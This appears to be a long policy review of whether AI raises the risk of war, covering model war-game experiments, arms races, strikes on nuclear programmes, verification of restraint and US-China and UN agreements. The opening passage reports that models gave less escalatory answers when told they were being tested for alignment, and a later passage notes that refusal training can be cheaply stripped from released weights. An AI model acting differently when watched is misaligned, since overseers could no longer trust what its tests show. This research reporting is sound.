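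Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on willingness in 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12 models when it was included. This change occurred mainly because success and public support mattered less, and the effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase across the group.

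Armed forces that tell a model they are testing its values may get more peaceful answers than it will give in use, though Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive.

### Drones, robots and retaliation

Experiments with people bear more directly on what governments would do. Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games to test whether losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he randomly assigned groups of national security professionals to scenarios that differed only in whether the aircraft had people on board. Players escalated less when the aircraft were drones.

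Random assignment makes it likely that the absence of a crew caused the difference. But the games do not show whether drones would lead to more incidents. The players also faced no public pressure for revenge.

RAND examined wider use of such machines in a 2020 war game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players handled a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because putting people at risk shows greater commitment. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's result, since a government that reacts less strongly to losing a drone may also deter less by sending one.

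The game shows how a flash war might begin, but not how likely one is. Wong and colleagues did not run a version without autonomous systems for comparison, and the result depended partly on how the designers expected the machines to behave.

Robots could also make governments more willing to start a war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation completed in 2023, examines this with a mathematical model of two major powers in a dispute over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can encourage an attack by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilising cheaper, so that rivals believe it would defend the third country.

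The author also tested whether robots would make the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention and found no significant effect. Moral arguments had the most influence on support. The null result is some evidence against the fear that machines remove public resistance to war, at least in Russia, but it does not rule out a small effect. An authoritarian government may also go to war without much public support.

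### Trusting AI and facing an unknown rival

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

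This partly fits the prediction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people trust AI too much at first, although complete beginners were wary of it. Most participants were not soldiers, whose training might reduce the bias, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers.

In the later rounds of its crisis games, CSIS tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI would lead to stronger military responses. The organisers fixed the rival's moves in advance, so every player faced the same attacks. Players judged how likely their own response was to cause nuclear escalation, first after limited strikes and again after much wider ones. These judgements did not differ significantly between players who had an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and players who did not.

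After the wider strikes, however, players without an estimate chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They hoped a forceful response would end the conflict and make up for what they did not know. Players with an estimate preferred limited strikes that left the rival a way out.

This supports the idea that secrecy about AI can make a war worse once it has begun. But CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if secrecy had no effect, six independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would produce at least one about 26 per cent of the time. The rival also escalated whatever the players did, so the games could not show whether restraint would have worked.

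### How far the results go

The experiments most strongly support the claim that language models are unreliable advisers in a crisis. Several teams found that small changes to a prompt could alter a model's answer, and Jensen and colleagues found that the answer could change even when the prompt stayed the same. The experiments give much less support to the claim that models are naturally warlike. Models were most aggressive when the rules rewarded aggression, and the same model could be restrained under different rules.

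Lin-Greenberg's games moderately support the idea that people retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. The evidence for accidental escalation between autonomous systems is weaker, because it comes from a single game with human players and from simulations that added accidents on purpose. None of these studies tests whether leaders would start a preventive war to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

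A simulated leader does not fear death or answer to voters. Payne suggests that fear restrained John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a language model may lack this restraint. Human players are not in real danger either, but they bring fears and professional habits to the game. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons, perhaps because the computers did not fully account for the human toll.

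### A better test

Armed forces are more likely to use language models as advisers than to let them make decisions about war on their own. A better experiment would therefore put teams of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis and give only some teams AI advice. Researchers would vary the deadline without changing the scenario, let players propose their own responses and give them good reasons to value peace. They would also not tell the model that it was being tested.

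An experiment to test whether AI advice makes teams more likely to escalate would need many more people than most war games. Suppose 10 per cent of teams would start a serious military escalation without AI advice and 20 per cent would do so with it. Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives.

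The same experiment could test automation bias by giving some teams a false AI-generated report, like the one about the Chinese ship in spring 2026. Other teams would receive the same report from a human analyst, and researchers would count how many teams in each group checked it before acting. The US military already runs exercises that connect its commands through AI-assisted networks, so it could add this test to them.

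## Do power shifts and arms races lead to war? The historical record

We can learn little about preventive war from experiments, but past governments have watched their rivals build battleships, missiles and atomic bombs. Most armed themselves in response, several considered attacking, and a few attacked.

### Disputes that became wars

Governments have long argued that preparing for war keeps the peace, while the security dilemma suggests that arming makes war more likely. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to test these views using 99 disputes between major powers. He measured how fast each side had been arming before the dispute and multiplied the two growth rates, which was meant to give a high result only when both sides were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after such an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

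Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, could not reproduce Wallace's finding. Most of Wallace's supporting cases came from the two world wars, and he counted each pair of enemies separately, so a single war supplied many cases. His index also multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so a one-sided build-up could score as high as a race. Growth of 25 per cent a year in one state and 4 per cent in the other gives 100, the same as 10 per cent in both. Diehl instead counted a race only when both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year over three years.

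Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried Diehl's measure and a rival one on several lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arming and war with every combination, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars changed little. The last row of the table gives one of her results, using Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
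|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as large as Diehl's would appear about 30 per cent of the time, but one as large as Sample's would appear only about three times in 10,000. These figures assume that the disputes are independent, which is doubtful when several belong to the same war. Even in Sample's data, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war.

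### Rivalry or arming?

Sample's result does not show that arming causes war, because bitter rivals have more reason than other states both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

Rivalry could produce figures close to those Sample found even if arming had no effect on the risk of war. Suppose 30 per cent of disputes between bitter rivals become wars, compared with 5 per cent of disputes between other states, whether or not either side has been arming. Suppose also that bitter rivals account for 40 of the 50 disputes that follow an arms race, but only 40 of the 200 that do not. Then 25 per cent of the disputes that follow an arms race become wars, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

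Studies that look only at disputes also miss any arms race that frightens both sides so much that they avoid disputes altogether, a problem that Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) set out to fix in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. For example, 100 pairs of rivals that race might have 15 disputes, of which 3 become wars, while another 100 pairs that do not race have 50 disputes, of which 5 become wars. A study of disputes would find a 20 per cent risk of war after an arms race and a 10 per cent risk without one, even though the pairs that raced fought fewer wars.

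Gibler and colleagues therefore looked for arms races between established rivals whether or not a dispute had followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against deterrence. In newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, 21 per cent of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, against 8 per cent of the others, though the coding of build-ups is still provisional. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the effect of hostility, but not all of it, because rivals may arm most when they already expect to fight.

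Wallace's more modest conclusion, that an arms race is an early warning of war, has held up better than his numbers. It is still uncertain how much the arming itself adds to the danger.

### Britain, Germany and the dreadnoughts

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is probably the best-known example, and it shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. This erased much of Britain's lead and let Germany compete on more equal terms.

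In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, so Britain ordered eight large warships in a single year's programme. The German fleet turned out to be much smaller than forecast. The naval race worsened relations between the two countries and made Britain more willing to side with France and Russia.

But Britain was clearly ahead in the naval race by 1912, when Germany began to put more of its money into the army. War came two years later, out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. By then German generals worried more about Russia, whose army and railways were due to become much stronger by about 1917, and some of them wanted to fight before that happened. Historians still argue about the causes of the war. The naval race helps explain why Britain joined, but the German wish to fight Russia early probably did more to start the war.

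In 1904 Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that Britain launch a preventive attack and destroy the German fleet in harbour while it was still small. The king thought Fisher must be mad, and the government never tried it.

### Power shifts that rivals cannot see

The industrial revolution changed the balance of power far more than any fleet did. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites estimates that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land, though they had taken some of it, including much of the Americas, before they industrialised.

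China did not start a preventive war against Europe, because the shift in power was gradual and China was too weak to stop it by the time its scale was obvious. The wars came when European states used their new strength to attack China. This history supports a state's fear of being attacked if it falls behind, but it is not a precedent for that state attacking first.

Factories spread over decades as part of ordinary economic growth, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts happen because a government chooses to invest in military strength. In Fearon's model of preventive war, state A grows stronger regardless of what it chooses. If A must choose to invest, its rival B can try to deter it by threatening to attack as soon as it starts. Debs and Monteiro show that when B can see the investment perfectly, this threat works and peace prevails.

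The danger comes from investments that B might miss. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs A 10 and is worth 30 if A finishes it. If B discovers the programme, it will attack, and A will lose another 50. A therefore gains 20 if the programme stays hidden and loses 60 if B discovers it. The programme is worth the risk only if B has less than a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. A higher chance of detection deters A.

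Below that level, B knows that A is tempted to start a programme. B may then attack without conclusive evidence, and A may be unable to prove that it has no programme. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for a strike on a rival's AI are attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, and only a handful in peacetime.

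Governments considered many more attacks on nuclear facilities than they made. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called off the raid at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant and did not get it. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea's facilities, and William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that officials had been prepared to risk a war. The two countries reached a deal instead, which held for some years.

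Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, between 1941 and 2000. They found that the decision to attack depended on how threatened a government felt, and that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. Attacks and plans were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

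Every non-nuclear state in Fuhrmann's survey that was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also sought or built nuclear weapons. This suggests that in a race to superintelligence, it would matter which state was ahead. A government might tolerate a friendly state's project but consider bombing an enemy's, even if the two systems were identical.

### When governments attacked and when they held back

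The finding about retaliation seems surprising given the best-known cases of restraint. The table compares two of those cases with four decisions to attack. Its judgements are rough, and six cases chosen for contrast cannot prove a general rule.

| Case | Expected cost of attacking | Certainty about the programme | Target's ability to retaliate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Very high: another world war | Low: sites and timing poorly known | High: could invade Western Europe | No attack |
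| US and China, 1963–64 | High: perhaps a war in Asia | Fairly high: a test was clearly coming | Fairly high: a huge army near US allies | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Fairly low: lost aircraft, condemnation | High about the reactor, disputed about its purpose | Low: already at war with Iran | Attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Moderate: a possible border war | High about the reactor | Moderate: missiles, but a weaker army | Attack |
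| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025 | Fairly high: missile attacks, disrupted oil supplies | High about enrichment, low about a decision to build a bomb | Moderate: missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Attack |
| The US, Israel and Iran, 2026 | High: a regional war | Lower: inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium was | Moderate: weakened, but able to hit Gulf states | Attack |

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had few of them until about 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely not have a bomb until 1953, but it tested its first in August 1949. Some Americans still called for a preventive attack in the 1950s, but their government refused.

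In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered stopping China from building nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using tactical nuclear weapons. American officials decided against acting because they thought the military consequences would be too serious. They expected China to test a plutonium bomb, but the first one it tested, in October 1964, used uranium. Less than eight years later, an American president visited Beijing.

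Israel had a much easier target in 1981, because Iraq's programme depended heavily on one French-built reactor, Osiraq. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Its longer-term success is disputed, because Iraq went on to pursue the bomb in secret. During the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed.

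The Syrian case comes close to a controlled comparison because two governments considered bombing the same reactor. Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, expecting "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel, which borders Syria and had fought it several times, bombed the reactor in September 2007. The military facts were the same for both governments, so their different decisions support Fuhrmann and Kreps's emphasis on perceived threat.

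Iran was a harder target because its programme had several important sites, one of them deep under a mountain. Fuhrmann had warned that Iran might respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack. American intelligence had judged a few months earlier that Iran was not building a bomb. Iranian missiles killed around 30 people in Israel. The United States and Israel attacked again less than a year later, and this time the fighting spread to the Gulf states. A second war so soon suggests that the 2025 bombing had not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, though the programme was not the only issue in 2026.

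The target's ability to retaliate separates the attacks from the cases of restraint better than certainty does. Iraq, Syria and Iran could hurt an attacker but not destroy it, while a war with the Soviet Union or China could have been a catastrophe. The United States was surer of China's intentions in 1964, when it held back, than of Iran's in 2025, when it attacked. Fuhrmann and Kreps may have found little effect from retaliation because most of the states in their data could not threaten that much harm.

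Fuhrmann's survey includes no peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had nuclear weapons, though the Soviet Union seriously considered one against China in 1969. This is the most reassuring part of the record for AI, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash apply the theory of preventive war to AGI and also estimate that the risk is low.

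### How well the comparison fits AI

Companies build most advanced AI, and they do it for profit. An article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that the leading companies are not mainly making weapons. AI could therefore be easier to observe than a secret bomb, because companies publicise their best results to attract customers. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this openness should make both secret bids for power and mistaken attacks less likely. But a company may keep its strongest system for internal use, and it may exaggerate what its products can do. CEPA adds that there are so many measures of progress that someone who picks among them carefully can support almost any claim about who is ahead.

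A civilian purpose has not protected nuclear facilities from attack. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq research reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power plant at Bushehr while it was still under construction. Governments might therefore attack a data centre even if hospitals and banks use it. However, destroying a data centre would cut off services to far more people than destroying Osiraq did, possibly including customers in the attacker's own country.

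AI is also much easier to copy than a reactor, which takes years to rebuild. A laboratory can keep its model weights at several sites and restart on other chips, so an attack like the one on Osiraq would achieve less. Chip factories are more like reactors, because there are few of them and they are hard to replace. The Allies hoped to exploit the same weakness in the Second World War, when they repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water. In November 1943 they dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back by a few months.

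The biggest difference between advanced AI and these nuclear cases may be that AI has no clear threshold. After a first nuclear test, everyone knows that prevention has failed, so American officials in 1964 knew roughly how long they had to stop China. Israel had a similar deadline in 1981 and 2007, because bombing a reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material. There is no agreed event that would mark the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. Without a deadline, a worried government can keep postponing an attack, which is what most governments in these cases preferred to do. But it also never reaches a point where it can accept that it is too late, as Washington did with China.

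### Is AI an arms race?

The statistics on arms races apply to AI only if states are in an AI arms race, and Scharre argued in 2021 that they were not. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applied Wallace's spending test. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by as much as 25. One estimate put American military spending on AI research in 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons.

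Events since then have weakened his case. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that military AI "is going to be a race", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Vice President JD Vance and Senator Ted Cruz have cited competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, describes two barely controlled races, one between about five American companies and the other between the United States and China.

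Only the contest between the two countries could count as an arms race, and politicians can talk about racing without spending more. But Scharre's spending test could miss a real arms race. If American military spending on AI had grown by 50 per cent a year from $5 billion in 2020, it would have reached about $57 billion by 2026. That rapid build-up would have added only about 1 per cent a year to a $700 billion budget, far below Wallace's threshold. The studies of arms races counted total spending or troops, so they provide little evidence about a race in software, whether or not it counts as an arms race.

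Scharre called the competition a security dilemma and feared that armed forces would skip tests to deploy systems before their rivals. Schedule pressure led the V-22 Osprey aircraft programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it might encourage the same shortcuts. Hegseth has since said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

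## Can states make restraint credible?

A declining state is tempted to attack because it cannot trust its rival with new power. If the rival could credibly promise restraint, the temptation would weaken. The United States and China have made few promises of restraint on AI, and outsiders can check hardly any of them.

### What a leading state could promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI policy researchers Patell and Guest, examines a narrow promise the United States could make: not to threaten any rival country's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The United States could still build advanced AI and compete in other ways. Patell and Guest think the promise would serve American interests, because a war with a country nearly as powerful would do great harm to the United States even if it was likely to win.

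They warn that a dominant country could ignore penalties that seem large today, and that domination might become more attractive once it is within reach.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to compare types of promise. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating the rival. If it spends 40 on gestures of goodwill, it loses that money whatever it does later, and domination is still worth 100. It will pay the 40 to avoid an attack in the meantime, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture.

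A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is large enough. With a penalty of 40, an aggressive leader still gains 60 from domination. Once the penalty reaches 100, even an aggressive leader gains nothing, and the rival can relax without knowing which type it faces.

The measures the United States could take soon have fairly small downsides. It could make public pledges, hold regular talks with its rivals and appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Efforts to reassure rivals would have to involve private companies, partly because rivals may not distinguish them from the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as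 part of American state power.

Congress could also take more control over decisions to use force, though it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a first strike by machines, which could involve no members of the armed forces and be over in an hour.

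Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these measures would be enough, but think several together might be. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

### Chips as hostages and weapons that cannot attack first

Larger penalties would require more unusual arrangements. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips suit this purpose better than money, because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still benefit from them. If it deposited money, it could wait until it got the money back and then attack.

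The deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination. An aggressive United States might try to recapture the chips by force, but it would then have to attack both its rival and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. The idea also conflicts with current American policy, since the November 2026 export rule tightened control over who can use American chips abroad.

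Another option is to build weapons that cannot attack first. For example, a missile could have a lock that disabled it when it crossed a rival's border. The rival would need to know that nobody could remove the lock and that the United States had few other weapons. A weapon that had to detect whether its owner was under attack would be harder to build, because the owner could fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked.

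A penalty could also take effect automatically. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. They compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025, and the sanctions returned over Russian and Chinese objections. An automatic penalty can take effect, then, even when great powers oppose it. But these sanctions punished a much weaker state, and the United States and Israel still attacked Iran again in 2026.

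Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they are not sure that it should.

### Why uncertainty helps

Restraint is hardest to demonstrate to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. A real government would probably be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and what it would do with it. Patell and Guest expect modest measures to work much better with such a government. The measures only need to reassure the rival enough that waiting looks better than war.

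Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it, and 30 by fighting a war that was certain to prevent this. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, it will attack if it puts the chance that the United States would abuse that advantage above 30 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, it will attack only if it puts the chance of abuse above 75 per cent (30 divided by 40). Measures that cut its estimate of abuse from 80 to 70 per cent would then prevent a war. The same measures would not prevent one if the rival were sure of the American advantage, because 70 per cent is still above the 30 per cent threshold.

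The rival might also expect to catch up eventually. It would then need to trust the promise only while the American lead lasted.

If progress in AI removed the rival's doubts, the United States might not have time to arrange stronger measures. It would therefore have to prepare them while they still seemed unnecessary, when Congress and the public would be least willing to pay for them.

### What inspectors would have to check

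If a state promises to limit its AI systems themselves, other states need a way to verify that it is keeping the promise. Patell and Guest say that a rival would have to believe that the powerful systems it knows about cannot or will not help to dominate it, and that no other such systems exist. Both are difficult to establish.

Chips are probably the easiest place to start, since few factories can make the best ones and a large project needs thousands. Inspectors could compare factory records with what they find in data centres. Governments now have only estimates, partly because of smuggling. Satellites can help find large data centres, but a government could spread a project across smaller sites.

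To check what the chips are doing, inspectors would need information from the developer or from the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that permitted training had produced them. If a government secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. The method fails if the government keeps those 1,000 chips at a site inspectors do not know about.

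It also requires hardware that its owner cannot secretly alter. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips that can enforce flexible limits on their own use could take "several years" to develop.

Testing a finished model is possible now, but the results may no longer apply if the model is later changed. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the model in use is still the one they tested.

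Deployed weapons may be the hardest to check. Inspectors can count drones, but a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not. A software update could remove the approval step as soon as the inspectors left. An army's records might show who approved each past attack, if the army kept them honestly and was willing to share them with its enemies.

### Why civilian uses make arms control harder

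Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why technologies with both civilian and military uses are often hard to bring under arms control. The difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Having both uses does not prevent an agreement by itself, since almost every technology has both.

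When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need close access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access reveals many other secrets, and states are least likely to reach an agreement.

Missile silos are distinctive, so states can count them from satellite images without sending anyone inside. Uranium enrichment is harder to monitor because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But there are few enrichment plants, and inspecting one reveals little about the rest of the economy.

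Promises to limit military AI are hard to check. The same chips can train a translation program or a targeting system, and one data centre may hold trade secrets, medical records and military plans. A government might refuse inspections to protect this information even if it was keeping its promise, so its rival could not tell from a refusal whether the government was cheating.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that narrow agreements are more realistic than a general limit on AI. So far, the United States and China have chosen even narrower subjects and have not agreed on any inspections.

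### What the United States and China have agreed

The table lists what the two governments have agreed about AI and war, along with the latest decision from the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

| Agreement | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Nothing enforceable; the leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions on nuclear use |
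| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Talks by November and a way to communicate; no stated duty to report any particular incident |
| Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen | November 2026 | Nothing in writing |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Two more years of work by an expert group; no change to any weapon |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement at a meeting in Peru. It did not specify how much time or information the human should have, or whether AI could analyse warnings of an attack. It was also easy to make, because neither leader wanted to give up control of his nuclear weapons. But officials in both countries can still cite it if their armed forces propose automating a launch.

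The September 2026 agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. The announcement did not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

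A channel like this could help prevent a war by mistake. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could explain what happened and send Beijing the agent's records. But a channel is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

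The channel does much less to reduce the risk of preventive war, because explaining an accident does not address a state's fear of its rival's future power.

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

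Those two descriptions could lead to very different rules. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone cannot choose its own target. If the limit covers only major actions, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose targets during it. The second rule would do little to stop a flash war, which could begin with a clash too minor for the rule to cover.

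No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, carried by Rediff (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm a rule about military decisions.

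Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must be left to humans. He expects that otherwise commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). In September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. None of this contradicts a promise to involve humans in major operations, but a Chinese planner would probably pay more attention to the planned command than to an American official's description of a private conversation.

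Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used almost the same words in 1985. Two years later their governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch, which was much better evidence of their intentions than the statement.

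### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a week of talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Russia also held up formal meetings for much of the week by objecting to observers. Two European Union diplomats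 said Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). A Brazilian diplomat complained that some countries were "hiding behind Russia".

The member states agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group will report in 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

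This is a small step forward. The expert group's previous task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It reached consensus on those elements in 2026 and must now turn them into a full text. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's draft. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the major military powers that stayed out.

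The law already requires armed forces that use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These rules protect people once fighting has begun, but they do not stop two navies from sending out uncrewed ships that might provoke the other side.

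A new treaty could do more to prevent accidental war if it restricted weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban such weapons and those that directly target people. A treaty that banned only weapons that directly target people would not cover machines firing on other machines, which is how a flash war would probably start.

### Treaties enforced by force

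Some people who fear superintelligence think a treaty against it would need military enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should limit the computing power used to train any AI system. He wrote that they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the limit, even in a country that had not signed the treaty, and accept some risk of nuclear war. He believes superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, so a single project outside the treaty could defeat its purpose.

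MIRI researchers proposed a detailed agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At about 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need roughly five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. A hidden group of 1,600 would need less than three weeks, so the proposal has to cover such small groups of chips.

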